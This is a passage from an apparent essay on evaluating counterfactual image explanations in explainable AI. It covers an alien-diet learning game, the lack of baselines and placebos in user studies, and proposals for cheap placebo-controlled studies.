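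This result need not contradict the students' drawings, which were far from the originals, because drawing a clear 5 is a different task from working out an unknown rule. A close counterfactual may change only one or two plants, which makes it easier to see which one matters, while a plausible one may change several at once. Players also did not know what a normal alien diet looks like, so a plausible diet could not seem more familiar to them. Viewers of digits do know what a 9 looks like, and the closest counterfactual to a 7 may differ from it only by specks that nobody can interpret. The game therefore supports Wachter's preference for small changes when people can see and name them, but it is weak evidence for minimal changes to pixels.

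According to Delaney and colleagues, the same study found no evidence that players could tell the two kinds of counterfactual apart. If they couldn't, they learned more from one kind without noticing that it was better, and asking which kind they preferred would not have revealed the difference.

### Missing baselines and placebos

Suh and colleagues found that few papers on explanation methods test them on people. The tests that exist are often weak. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies of explanations. They report that most of the studies lacked such things as a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations or enough detail to be repeated. Most also used participants and settings that had little in common with those the explanations were meant for.

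The plain grid in the study by Sixt and colleagues is useful because it shows how much people can learn without an explanation. Without the grid, 84.5% correct answers would have looked like a clear success for counterfactual images. The chest X-ray study has suitable users and real images, but it compares animations only with heat maps, so it cannot show whether the radiologists would have done just as well with the prediction alone.

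A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the decision. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will satisfy users more than none, unless it is obviously false. It cites earlier research suggesting that placebos can satisfy users about as well as informative explanations. If this is right, a study that finds that users are more satisfied with counterfactual images than with no explanation shows very little about the images.

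Researchers could make placebo counterfactual images by running the same explainer on a different classifier, one that relies on other features. The images would come from the same generator and look just as good, but they would reflect the wrong classifier. If viewers rated them as highly as the real ones, the ratings would mostly reflect how well the generator makes images. If viewers also answered questions about the original classifier equally well with either set, they would have learned nothing specific to that classifier from the real images.

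Such a study need not cost much. Sixt and colleagues estimated in 2022 that comparing one explanation method with their plain grid would cost around £1,400, excluding software licences. A placebo group would add to the cost because it would need its own participants.
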